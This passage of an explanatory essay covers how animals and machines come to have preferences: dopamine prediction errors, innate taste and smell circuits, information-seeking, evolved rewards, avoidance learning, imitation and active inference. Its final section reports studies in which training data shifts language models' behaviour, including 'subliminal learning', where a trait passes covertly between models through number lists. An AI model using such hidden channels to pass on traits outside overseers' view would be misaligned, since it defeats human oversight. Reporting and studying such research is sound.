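After ten trials, the tone can give value to other cues. Suppose a light now comes on before the tone, and no juice follows. In temporal-difference learning, the fuller version of the model, the error includes the value of the next cue as well as any reward. The tone's value of 0.89 therefore raises the light's value from 0 to 0.18, although the light has never come before juice. But the tone loses value each time it sounds without juice. If the juice never returns, both cues eventually lose all their value, because that value depends on the primary reward.

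### What dopamine neurons signal

Some cells in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine in areas that control learning and movement, and their activity closely resembles the error in the table. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues first described this in monkeys. The cells fire briefly when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a tone predicts juice, they fire at the tone instead, and they briefly stop firing if the juice doesn't come. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, adds that the cells scale their response to how much rewards usually vary, so they respond more strongly to a small surprise when rewards are normally steady.

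Early recordings left some doubt about whether the cells were dopamine cells. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how Naoshige Uchida's laboratory removed much of that doubt by making dopamine cells sensitive to light, so that researchers could identify each one by its response to a flash.

The match with the formula is imperfect. According to *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, 12% of the cells in one earlier study of monkeys still responded to fully predictable rewards. Those monkeys had to make a choice first, so they may have been less sure of the reward than the experimenters were. Effort also affects the response, as Tanaka, O’Doherty and Sakagami (2019) found in *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*. The same reward produced stronger responses after a more demanding eye movement, and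 the monkeys learned faster after the harder task.

Punishment is a further complication, because dopamine cells respond to it differently depending on how often the animal is rewarded. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* (Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues, 2016) reports that when mice received few rewards, unpleasant events reduced the activity of most dopamine cells, as the formula predicts. If one smell predicted both a reward and a punishment, the response to the smell reflected their combined value. But when rewards were frequent, the cells also fired briefly at unpleasant events, which hid the error signal. An experimenter who recorded only when rewards were frequent might conclude that the cells respond to a punishment as they do to a reward.

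Another finding doesn't fit the simple chain from juice to tone to light. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which an animal first experiences cue A followed by cue B, with no reward, and then B alone followed by a reward. When A appears again, dopamine cells respond to it. In the simple model A should have no value, because B had none when the two were paired. The animal must have learned that A leads to B and later used this to predict the reward, so the prediction in the formula can draw on something like a world model.

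Dopamine cells compare a reward with a prediction, but this comparison doesn't explain why juice is a reward. The information that juice is good has to reach the cells from somewhere else.

### Smells that attract and repel

In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, biologists can trace an innate preference to a single pair of cells. The worm crawls towards diacetyl, a chemical that smells of butter, because two sensory cells called AWA carry a receptor for it. Another pair, called AWB, detects chemicals that the worm avoids. In 1997, Emily Troemel, Bruce Kimmel and Cornelia Bargmann bred worms with the diacetyl receptor in AWB instead of AWA, and these worms crawled away from diacetyl. Whether the worm treats a smell as good or bad therefore depends on which cells carry the receptor for it.

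A worm's inborn response to a smell is closer to a finished behaviour than to a reward, since the genes connect the smell almost directly to a movement. But Bargmann, Yun Zhang and Hang Lu showed in 2005 that worms also learn to avoid the smell of a harmful strain of bacteria after feeding on it. Worms that can't make serotonin don't learn this. The infection acts as the innate punishment, and the worm learns which smell predicts it.

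Innate and learned responses take partly separate routes in the fruit fly. Smell signals go both to the lateral horn, which supports many innate reactions, and to the mushroom body, which is needed for learning. Each side of the fly's brain has about 2,000 mushroom-body cells. A given smell activates a small, largely random set of them, so the fly's genes can't specify in advance what response each set should produce.

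A fly learns which smells to approach or avoid through its dopamine cells, some of which respond to sugar and others to an electric shock. If a shock follows a smell, dopamine weakens the connections from that smell's cells to output cells that promote approach, and the fly later avoids the smell. Sugar weakens the connections to output cells that promote avoidance. Researchers can produce the same avoidance without a shock by making the right dopamine cells sensitive to light and switching on a lamp while the fly smells something. The fly learns its responses to these smells, but which dopamine cells respond to sugar and which to a shock is fixed.

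### What the hypothalamus and brainstem fix in mammals

A rat's brainstem can evaluate tastes without the forebrain. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut the connections between the two in rats. The rats still swallowed sugar solution put into their mouths and pushed out bitter quinine. Such rats don't look for food by themselves, though, so the brainstem alone isn't enough for that.

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the body's needs. Its AgRP neurons become active when the body is short of energy. If experimenters activate these cells in a well-fed mouse, it eats as though it were starving. Mice also learn to avoid places and flavours experienced while the cells are active, which suggests that hunger works partly as a punishment that eating removes. The artificial needs in Metoyer's grid world worked the same way.

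An experiment with salt shows how far these built-in evaluations can override what an animal has learned. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) repeatedly showed rats a metal lever and then put a solution as salty as the Dead Sea into their mouths. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt, which they had never been before. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it and nibbled at it, although they hadn't yet tasted salt in their new state. In the simple model, the lever should have kept its negative value until the rats learned by experience that salt had become pleasant. Instead, they seem to have combined a learned fact, that salt follows the lever, with an innate rule, that salt is good when the body lacks it.

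This result fits a hypothesis about the whole brain that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described in a series of essays in 2022. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain's volume. He thinks it starts with no useful knowledge, like an untrained neural network, though genes determine its layout and learning rules. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Byrnes thinks genes specify its circuits in detail, including those that regulate the heart and those that send rewards to the learning part.

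A fixed circuit can detect sugar on the tongue, but it's harder to see how it could detect a good reputation. Byrnes suggests that the steering part has crude senses of its own, and that some areas of the learning part learn to predict the steering part's reactions. Because of these predictions, a person who once startled at a real spider can later feel fear at the thought of one. This resembles LeCun's pairing of a fixed cost with a learned critic.

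Byrnes calls the proposal a conjecture. He expects strong objections from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who believes that people are born with much richer mental abilities. The experiments with rats show that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain innate evaluations, which supports half of the proposal, but they don't show that the rest of the brain starts out without any.

### Monkeys that work for a view

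In 1953, the psychologist Robert Butler showed that monkeys will learn a task just to look at something. He put rhesus monkeys in a closed box with two doors, one marked with a blue card and the other with a yellow one. Only the door with the correct colour opened, and a monkey that pushed it could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned which colour to choose without food or water as a reward. In later experiments, they kept opening doors for hours, and did so more often to see another monkey or a moving toy train than to see an empty room.

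The view could still have been a means to something else. A monkey that hears noises outside its box might learn by looking whether there is danger or a keeper bringing food. In the wild, looking around often helps with a later decision, and Butler's monkeys had no way of knowing that it wouldn't help here.

Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) designed an experiment that excludes most such uses. On each trial, a thirsty monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it. Whichever it chose, a drink of water came a few seconds later, with equal chances of being large or small. After one target, a symbol showed which drink was coming, while after the other the symbol was random. Nothing the monkey did could change the size of the drink or make it come sooner. Both monkeys soon chose the informative target on the large majority of trials. The dopamine cells that responded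 to signs of a larger drink also responded more strongly to the informative target.

The symbol came after the monkey's only choice, so its value in decision theory was zero. An agent that gathered data only as a means to an end would pick each target about half the time. The monkeys' preference shows that they got something else from the symbol.

Pigeons will give up food for advance information. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) let them choose between two options. One led to food on 20% of trials, with a colour that showed immediately whether food was coming. The other led to food on 50% of trials, with colours that did not indicate whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, although it gave 60% less food.

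### Is the information itself the reward?

*To know or not to know?*, a review of such experiments in animals, describes one interpretation, that information is a primary reinforcer like food or water. In support, it cites recordings from people and monkeys in which midbrain dopamine cells represent the subjective value of both information and primary rewards. Some cells in the cortex also represent the value of information. Both species want information more when they are more uncertain, and prefer to have it early. An information-gain bonus would work in roughly this way. A symbol that settles an even chance between two drinks provides 1 bit, but one that settles a 90% chance provides only 0.47 bits on average.

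The main rival explanation is that animals enjoy looking forward to good things. Suppose a large drink is worth 1 and a small one nothing. The symbol after the informative target is worth 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 0.5. The symbol after the random target is also worth 0.5, so simple prediction-error learning gives no reason to prefer either target. But if the monkey gains an extra 0.3 from a pleasant wait when it knows a large drink is coming, and loses only 0.1 from a disappointing wait for a small one, the informative target is worth 0.5 × 1.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.6.

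*The value of what's to come* supports this second explanation with brain scans of people. While the subjects waited, activity in a region at the front of the brain followed the predicted pleasure of anticipation, separately from the ordinary expected reward. The midbrain areas that contain dopamine cells responded to advance information in line with the combined change in expected reward and anticipation. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to surprise, and its activity was linked to activity in the other two regions.

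If this is right, the animal seeks information to make the wait more pleasant. We can't tell from the dopamine recordings which of the two explanations is correct, since a cell that responds to anything valuable would respond either way. Under either explanation, though, animals seek information that can't improve any later choice.

Even so, usefulness may explain why this preference evolved. Advance notice of food or danger helps an animal so often in nature that a brain that always rewards it could do better than one that calculates its value each time. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument about exploration and play. They cite a large body of evidence that animals' enjoyment of both doesn't come from learning to associate them with food, and conclude that these rewards are primary and that evolution added them because they helped earlier generations reproduce.

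### Why evolution doesn't specify everything

A genome is too small to list the connections in a large brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections among 86 billion cells. Naming the target cell of each connection takes about 36 bits, so a full list would need 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 600,000 times as much as the genome holds. The roundworm has only about 7,000 connections, so its list would need 63,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million.

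The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It excludes a complete wiring list but not complex innate behaviour, because a short rule can build a large structure. A foal can stand within hours of its birth, and spiders spin webs without lessons. (Machines can escape the bottleneck by copying a whole trained network, as Gwern pointed out.)

A changing environment is probably the more important reason. Water is in a different place for each animal, so genes cannot record where it is, but they can help build a circuit that makes water rewarding to a thirsty animal. In Singh and colleagues' terms, the innate reward captures what all of a species' environments have in common, while each animal's learned values capture what is specific to its own environment.

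Learning can help evolution make a behaviour innate when the same behaviour is right for every individual. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this in a 1987 simulation. Each creature had 20 connections, and only one combination of settings was useful. Evolution alone never found it. Hinton and Nowlan then let creatures leave some connections open and try random settings for them up to 1,000 times in their lives. Creatures born with more of the correct settings succeeded sooner and had more offspring, so those settings spread. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It is weaker when the behaviour is very easy to learn, because a creature then gains little from being born with it.

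### Simulated evolution of rewards

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. They filled a simulated world with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the current situation was and did not change during the creature's life. The action network chose where to move and learned from a reward that was positive when the score rose and negative when it fell.

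The creatures judged what was good using only the scores from their innate evaluation networks. A creature whose network gave high scores to places near predators would learn to approach predators and soon die, while those with more helpful networks lived to reproduce. Evolution therefore affected the innate scores only through what creatures learned from them. Singh and colleagues point out that these scores work more like learned values than like primary rewards, because the network rates every situation on the way to food, not just the eating.

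Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, followed closely by those with learning alone. Those with evolution alone did much worse. Early in one long run, nearly all creatures inherited a high score for being near food, while their inborn movements varied. Later, nearly all were born approaching food, and the scores began to vary. Once approaching food was innate, an inaccurate score for food did a creature little harm, so selection no longer kept the scores accurate. Ackley and Littman called a related effect "shielding", in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. An evolved reward may therefore be a poor guide to what helps an animal survive today.

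The original chapter reported no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. They tested neural networks and short lists of if-then rules that can also learn. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out.

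| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | Not tested |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps, so the neural networks with evolution alone did slightly worse than chance. The order of the first three rows matches the original result, but adding evolution to neural networks that learned extended survival by only 61 steps. Replacing the networks with rule lists added 202 steps with evolution and 134 without it. These runs were short, and many populations were still alive at the end. Ackley and Littman saw their changes over millions of steps, so the new figures are weak evidence of how good a reward evolution can produce in the long run.

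In Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, the inherited reward is simple enough to read directly. Each creature earns

> reward = *w*₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × *w*₂ × force of movement

Each creature inherits two reward weights from its parent, one for food and one for movement, with small random changes, and keeps them for life. Creatures with more energy are less likely to die and more likely to reproduce. Eating adds energy, and the weight for food became positive, as one would expect. Moving uses energy, so one would expect a negative weight for movement, but evolution produced two results, a slightly negative weight and a strongly positive one. Creatures with the positive weight enjoyed movement itself and wasted energy, but they also survived. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was less plentiful, and the rewards stopped evolving when food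 was too abundant. In worlds that also contained poor or poisonous food, the weights for these foods were less stable than the weight for normal food. Selection seems to set a reward precisely only if mistakes about it often affect survival.

### When the best reward isn't fitness

If evolution favours creatures that eat, the obvious reward is one for eating. Singh and colleagues tested whether this is the best choice. They define the optimal reward for a learning agent as the one that gives the highest average fitness over the environments in which the agent might live:

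> *r*\* = the reward function *r* that maximizes the average of *F*(*h*)

Here *h* is the complete history of an agent that learns from *r* in one of these environments, and *F* gives that history's fitness. Singh and colleagues tried thousands of reward functions one by one and kept the best, rather than simulating evolution.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small world of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from one life to the next. The agent gained 1 point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Water gave no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, this one worked best:

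| State of the agent | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither of the states in the first two rows has any fitness value, but the best reward function scores the thirsty one 0.04 lower. Every reward function that did better than the best one based only on fitness included some penalty for thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

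An agent with unlimited time could manage with only a reward for eating, since it would eventually learn that drinking makes eating possible. With a penalty for thirst, an agent does not have to learn this in every lifetime. The best reward therefore depends on how long the agent lives and how well it learns, as well as on what fitness requires.

The second experiment produced something like curiosity. The world now contained two boxes, and the agent could eat only if it opened a closed box and ate immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could affect its fitness directly. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes. It gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so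 it had already learned how to open them when the food appeared, while agents with the best reward based only on fitness had to start learning at that point.

This supports the idea that evolution could favour a reward for exploring, but Singh and colleagues had made one easy to find. Each candidate reward could depend only on the agent's hunger and on whether the boxes were open, half open or closed. The result was a liking for boxes, which was useful because the food would be in a box in all of these worlds. The candidates didn't include a general reward for new information, like the one Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys may have.

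## Can a machine learn to seek and avoid without an innate reward?

Animals and many learning machines build their preferences out of rewards, so a system that never receives a reward should end up with no preferences. A short calculation makes the case. Suppose a robot rolls down a corridor with three positions and gets a shock worth −1 when it leaves the last one. It discounts later results by a factor of 0.9 per step. Each time it leaves a position, it corrects that position's value by

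> error = reward + 0.9 × value of the next position − value of the position it left

The table shows the values if the robot corrects the full error every time.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | −0.9 | −1 |
| After trip 3 and all later trips | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |
| After any number of trips without a shock signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

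If no circuit in the robot registers the shock as a punishment, every error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, and the values stay at zero however badly the current damages the motors. Random starting values don't help for long. If all three start at 0.5, they fall to zero within three trips.

Such a robot may still learn to predict perfectly that 300 volts follow position 3, but it has no reason to turn round. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, make a similar point about goals in general. A teacher could tell a machine what to aim for, but then the goals come from the teacher, and patterns in the machine's observations can't reveal what its goals should be. That leaves reward, so Rolf and Asada treat goals as abstractions of rewards. Even a crude reward can work. In one of their experiments, rewarding a system for visually striking sights was enough for it to pick out its own hand and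 treat objects as things to reach for. Corbacho's self-constructive agent also has internal drives from the beginning, although it typically starts with no knowledge of cause and effect.

The corridor argument is a good reason to think that preferences need some unlearned source, but it doesn't show that this source must be a reward the system receives during its own learning. The corridor robot derives its values from rewards and its behaviour from those values, while other systems get their behaviour in other ways.

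### What keeps avoidance going after the shocks stop

Avoidance looks like a counterexample. A rat that has learned to leave a corridor before it is shocked keeps leaving, even though it no longer gets shocks. *Safety out of control* explains that this troubled early learning theorists. Bad events are absent most of the time, so it was hard to see how the absence of a shock could strengthen a particular action.

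*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews the two-factor theory that the psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed in 1947. In this theory, an animal first learns to fear a tone that comes before a shock. It then takes an action that gets it away from the tone, and the drop in fear rewards that action. Mowrer regarded avoiding the shock as a by-product.

If fear drives avoidance, removing the fear should end it. Richard Solomon and his colleagues taught dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer to avoid a shock. They then switched off the shock and played the buzzer repeatedly, which normally reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping for a long time. Rats also learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals without a warning signal. Supporters of the fear theory reply that the passage of time can serve as a warning, and Baron and Perone still considered the theory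 viable in *Explaining avoidance* (2001).

Prediction errors offer a more exact version of Mowrer's idea. Suppose the corridor has a side door at position 1 that leads to a safe room with a value of zero. If a robot has learned the values in the table and leaves through the door, it gets no reward, but its prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−0.81) = 0.81. The outcome is better than the robot predicted, which strengthens the action of leaving. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes the general principle that a change in predicted punishment can drive learning when no punishment arrives.

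As the robot keeps leaving safely, the value of position 1 rises and the error shrinks. The robot still doesn't stop leaving, because it never revisits positions 2 and 3, so their values stay at −0.9 and −1. This could explain why the dogs kept jumping when they had little fear left.

Leaving usually takes some effort. The simulated rats in *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* lose 0.2 for each lever press that prevents a shock, and 4 or 8 for each shock. If the corridor robot also loses 0.2 by leaving, it will stop leaving once staying looks better than −0.2. After someone switches off the shock, the robot can discover the change only by walking the whole corridor by mistake. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first such walk raises only the value of position 3, from −1 to −0.8. The robot needs 13 such walks before staying looks better. If it makes this mistake once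 in ten trips, its avoidance will last for about 130 trips.

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which rodents behave in a broadly similar way. The animals first received inescapable shocks about 10 seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then opened an escape route and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the animals left sooner and sooner to avoid a shock that no longer came. They kept leaving early for many more trials, but after 270 trials they stayed past the time when the shock used to come.

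An animal that can't leave should learn faster that a warning signal no longer means danger, because it has to stay and find out that nothing happens. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* (Macdonald, Ma and colleagues, 2026), mice spent a session behind a transparent barrier that stopped them from escaping, while the warning signal came without a shock. When the researchers removed the barrier, the mice avoided about half as often as before.

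Moutoussis and colleagues prove that a consistent reasoner should think a place safer after each harmless visit. Suppose an animal gives a corridor a 10% chance of being safe and believes that a dangerous corridor delivers a shock on half of all visits. After one visit without a shock, the chance that the corridor is safe is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 18%. After five such visits, it is 78%. People with anxiety disorders often don't improve like this. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that these people may count a harmless visit as a near miss, and so as further evidence of danger.

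Brain recordings give mixed support to the idea that safety works as a reward. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* reported that dopamine rose in seven mice when an expected shock failed to come. When Macdonald and colleagues silenced one input to the same brain region at the moment mice reached safety, the mice then avoided less reliably. In a learning model, a lower value for safety accounted for this, rather than slower learning, though the groups had only seven or eight animals. However, Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement* that dopamine fell when rats saw the lever that would prevent a shock, but rose at levers for food or company. Three earlier studies had reported increases in rats that pressed a lever to avoid shocks.

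Whichever account is right, avoidance depends on an existing preference. The side door produced an error of 0.81 only because earlier shocks had lowered the value of position 1. A robot without a shock signal would get an error of zero at the door, so it would have no reason to prefer leaving to staying.

### Learning a maze before it contains food

Animals can learn before they receive any reward, as the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed in 1930. Their rats ran a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook chart of the results, shows that the rats that first found food on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those that had found it every day. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, another chart of the study, shows that the rats that never found food improved only a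 little over 17 days.

Ormrod (2008) explains this with Tolman's distinction between learning and performance. On this account, the rats had learned the maze earlier, but their behaviour didn't show it until they had a use for the knowledge. The simple learning rule can't easily account for such a sudden change. In the corridor, even at the highest learning rate, the effect of the shock took three trips to reach position 1. One meal at the end of the maze improved the rats' choices along the whole route, so they probably had some kind of map that let them work out the value of each turn.

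The comparison has weaknesses, because Tolman and Honzik took the groups from two separate studies and the rats may have found some reward in exploring or in getting out of the maze. But even if the rats learned the map without reward, they hurried to the end only once it had food, and the value of food to a hungry rat is innate.

Reward-free exploration gives machines a similar task. The machine first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and has to find a good policy for each, using only what it recorded while exploring. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) states the usual standard of success. With high probability, the machine's policy must come within a small amount *ε* of the best possible result for any reward function in the permitted set.

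*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the number of exploratory trips only has to grow in proportion to

> *S*²*A*/*ε*²

where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. The full formula also includes a factor for the length of a trip and some logarithms. For a town with 20 junctions, 4 possible actions and an *ε* of 0.1, the expression comes to 160,000. Twice as many junctions would require four times as many trips. But the same records then serve for any number of tasks, from parcel delivery to counting potholes.

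A learner that sees the reward for its one task from the start needs a number of trips roughly proportional to *SA*/*ε*², which is 8,000 in this town. If the other factors were equal, exploring without reward would therefore take fewer trips in total once the machine had more than about 20 different tasks to learn. This comparison is very rough, but it shows why a machine with many possible future uses might do well to learn its surroundings first.

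The algorithm in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) explores without a task reward, but it uses an exploration reward based on its own uncertainty. "Reward-free" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because this exploration reward is a built-in form of curiosity. A machine with no preference at all could only explore at random, which is very slow.

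### Copying someone who already has preferences

An animal can't learn from a danger that kills it on the first encounter, so some of its caution has to be innate, such as a tendency to freeze or flee, which needs no reward. It may learn more caution by watching others. Krypotos and colleagues point out that people can learn to avoid dogs by seeing someone else's fear or by being told that dogs often attack.

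Machines can learn by copying too. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, designers record what people did in many situations. They then adjust the machine's policy *π* to reduce

> loss = −Σ log *π*(the person's action | the situation)

The loss is lowest when the policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the drivers in the records always turned back at flooded streets, a delivery robot trained on those records will probably turn back too. It never receives a punishment for getting wet and needs no estimate of how bad a flood is. The corridor argument doesn't apply to this robot, because its policy doesn't come from learned values.

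The robot's preference for dry streets comes from the drivers, who had their own reasons to avoid water, and from whoever decided which drivers to record. Trained on records of reckless drivers, the same algorithm would produce a reckless robot. The loss is also a standard that the robot didn't learn. It compares the robot's action with a correct one, while a reward only grades whatever the robot did.

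A robot that copies drivers' actions doesn't learn the reasons for them. Suppose it makes a wrong turn at 1% of junctions. On 18% of trips with 20 junctions, it will make at least one wrong turn, and it may then end up on a street none of the drivers used. A robot with a goal and a map could work out a new route from there, but one that only copies has no example to follow. It could also pick up the drivers' habit of checking traffic cameras without learning why they do it.

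In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine searches for a reward function that would explain what the drivers did, and then plans or trains with that function. Nobody writes the reward by hand, but the machine's preferences still come from the drivers.

### Behaviour that evolves without any reward signal

Evolution can also produce seeking and avoiding without first producing a reward. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures that move left and right while blocks fall towards them one at a time. They should catch blocks of width 1, which stand for food, and avoid blocks of width 3, which stand for danger. Each creature has at most 2 sensors, 2 motors and 4 hidden elements, and its genes determine how these connect and respond.

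The program counts how many blocks each creature handled correctly and uses the count to decide which creatures reproduce, but nothing inside a creature registers a catch as good. All 50 populations started with creatures whose parts weren't connected. After 60,000 generations, 13 of them had evolved creatures that made no mistakes.

These creatures seek small blocks and avoid large ones because of the selection rule, which the experimenters wrote. They cannot revise this preference during their lives. If large blocks became food, the living generation would keep avoiding them, and only further selection could change the behaviour. Creatures that inherit a reward and learn from it, like those in Ackley and Littman's simulation, can adjust their actions to new surroundings, though their reward stays the same.

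Albantakis asks whether catching small blocks is the creature's own goal or only an observer's description. She argues that only a system whose parts influence each other in the right way exists as a unit that could have a goal of its own. This argument relies on integrated information theory, which many researchers dispute. In 6 of the 13 successful populations, the creatures had feedback connections, so some of their parts influenced each other in both directions. The creatures in the other 7 passed signals only forwards. Both kinds solved the task perfectly, so success at seeking and avoiding doesn't show whether the goal is the creature's own.

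### Keeping a set point

A set point is a level that a system acts to maintain, such as 20 degrees on a thermostat. Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards a system each time it moves closer to a set point, much as Metoyer's grid-world agents earned reward by reducing their needs.

Suppose a robot tries to keep its battery at 80%, and its reward is the reduction in the squared difference from that level. Charging from 50% to 60% earns 0.3² − 0.2², or 0.05. Charging from 70% to 80% earns only 0.01, and going on to 90% loses 0.01. The reward for the same amount of charge therefore depends on how full the battery already is. A rule like this could explain why rats that were short of salt approached a lever they had learned to avoid.

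A system can also use a set point without receiving a reward. It could learn how its actions affect its battery's charge, find out later that the charge should stay at 80%, and choose whichever plan keeps it closest to that level. This resembles reward-free exploration, with a target in place of a reward function. Rolf and Asada prove that targets and reward functions are largely interchangeable, because any reward function can be rewritten as a goal and a measure of how far the agent's results are from it, plus some correction terms.

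The set point still has to come from somewhere. Evolution sets the target for body temperature, and an engineer sets the target for a battery. LeCun's fixed cost module can store such targets in a machine.

A set point can also make a machine gather data. A survey robot might have the target of keeping its picture of every street less than a week old. It would go out when pictures became too old and stop when they were all fresh. Unlike a robot with a novelty bonus, it would gain nothing from photographing a street again the next day, even if someone had repainted every house overnight.

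### Active inference and preferred observations

Active inference is a theory of brains and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with many colleagues. It describes an agent's preferences as probabilities. Instead of a reward for being warm, an animal has a built-in "expectation" that it will be warm, and it acts to make this come true. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, *G*, which in a common form is

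> *G*(plan) = −E[log *p*(*o* | *C*)] − E[KL( *q*(*s* | *o*, plan) ‖ *q*(*s* | plan) )]

Here *o* is what the agent will observe, *C* represents its preferences, *s* is the hidden state of the world and *q* represents the agent's beliefs. E is the average over the agent's predictions. The first term is large when the plan leads to observations that the agent doesn't prefer. The second term subtracts the expected information gain about the hidden state.

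Suppose the delivery robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to arriving on time and 0.1 to arriving late. On a familiar street, it arrives on time on 80% of days, at random. A new street is either always fast or always slow, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that it is fast. The table gives the results in bits.

| Plan | First term | Information gain | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar street | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
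| New street | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The new street is more likely to make the robot late, but the robot tries it because one trip will reveal whether it is fast or slow. After that, there is nothing left to learn, and *G* for the new street becomes 0.15 if it is fast and 3.32 if slow, so the robot keeps using it only if it is fast. The familiar street brings no information gain, like the random screen in the comparison of curiosity bonuses.

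If the robot has no preference between arriving on time and arriving late, both get a probability of 0.5. *G* is then 1 for the familiar street and 0.12 for the new one. The robot explores as before, but once it knows the new street, it has no preference between the two. An active-inference agent can therefore be curious without preferring any other outcome.

Mathematically, log *p*(*o* | *C*) acts as a reward, and the information gain acts as a curiosity bonus. The theory combines them in one formula, in the same unit, but it doesn't explain why the robot should prefer to be on time, so a designer or evolution has to supply *C*.

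In some versions, the agent learns *C* by coming to prefer what it often observes. Of these methods, this probably comes closest to producing preferences without an innate source, since nobody specifies which observations are good. A robot that spent its first month in traffic jams might come to prefer them. But the rule that familiar things are good is itself unlearned. A machine that tried to choose its first goal would face the same problem, because it would need a standard for comparing the candidates, or at least a rule for picking one at random.

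### How language models acquire preferences

A language model is first trained to imitate a vast collection of writing by lowering −log *p*(next word). The model gets no reward for liking anything, but the text records what people want, fear and avoid. People can also learn to avoid things through symbols. In an experiment that Krypotos and colleagues describe, volunteers learned to group arbitrary shapes and then received shocks paired with one of them. Afterwards, they avoided other shapes in the same group, which had never been paired with a shock.

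After this training alone, a model has no single set of preferences. It can continue a letter from someone who loves spiders as fluently as one from someone who hates them. But the training text influences which preferences the model is likely to show. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on collections of text that differed in how they portrayed AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced a score for harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

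A model can even pick up a preference from text that doesn't mention it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these lists, without giving it any reward. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect didn't generally carry over between models with different origins, so the numbers probably don't contain a message about owls that any reader could find.

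Developers then usually show the model examples of good answers, which is imitation again, and afterwards train it with reward. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to score them so that

> probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. The language model then trains to earn high scores. A network had to learn this reward, so it isn't innate in the way the taste of sugar is. But it still comes from outside the language model, because the people who made the comparisons supplied the preferences. For other tasks, a program checks whether the answer is correct.

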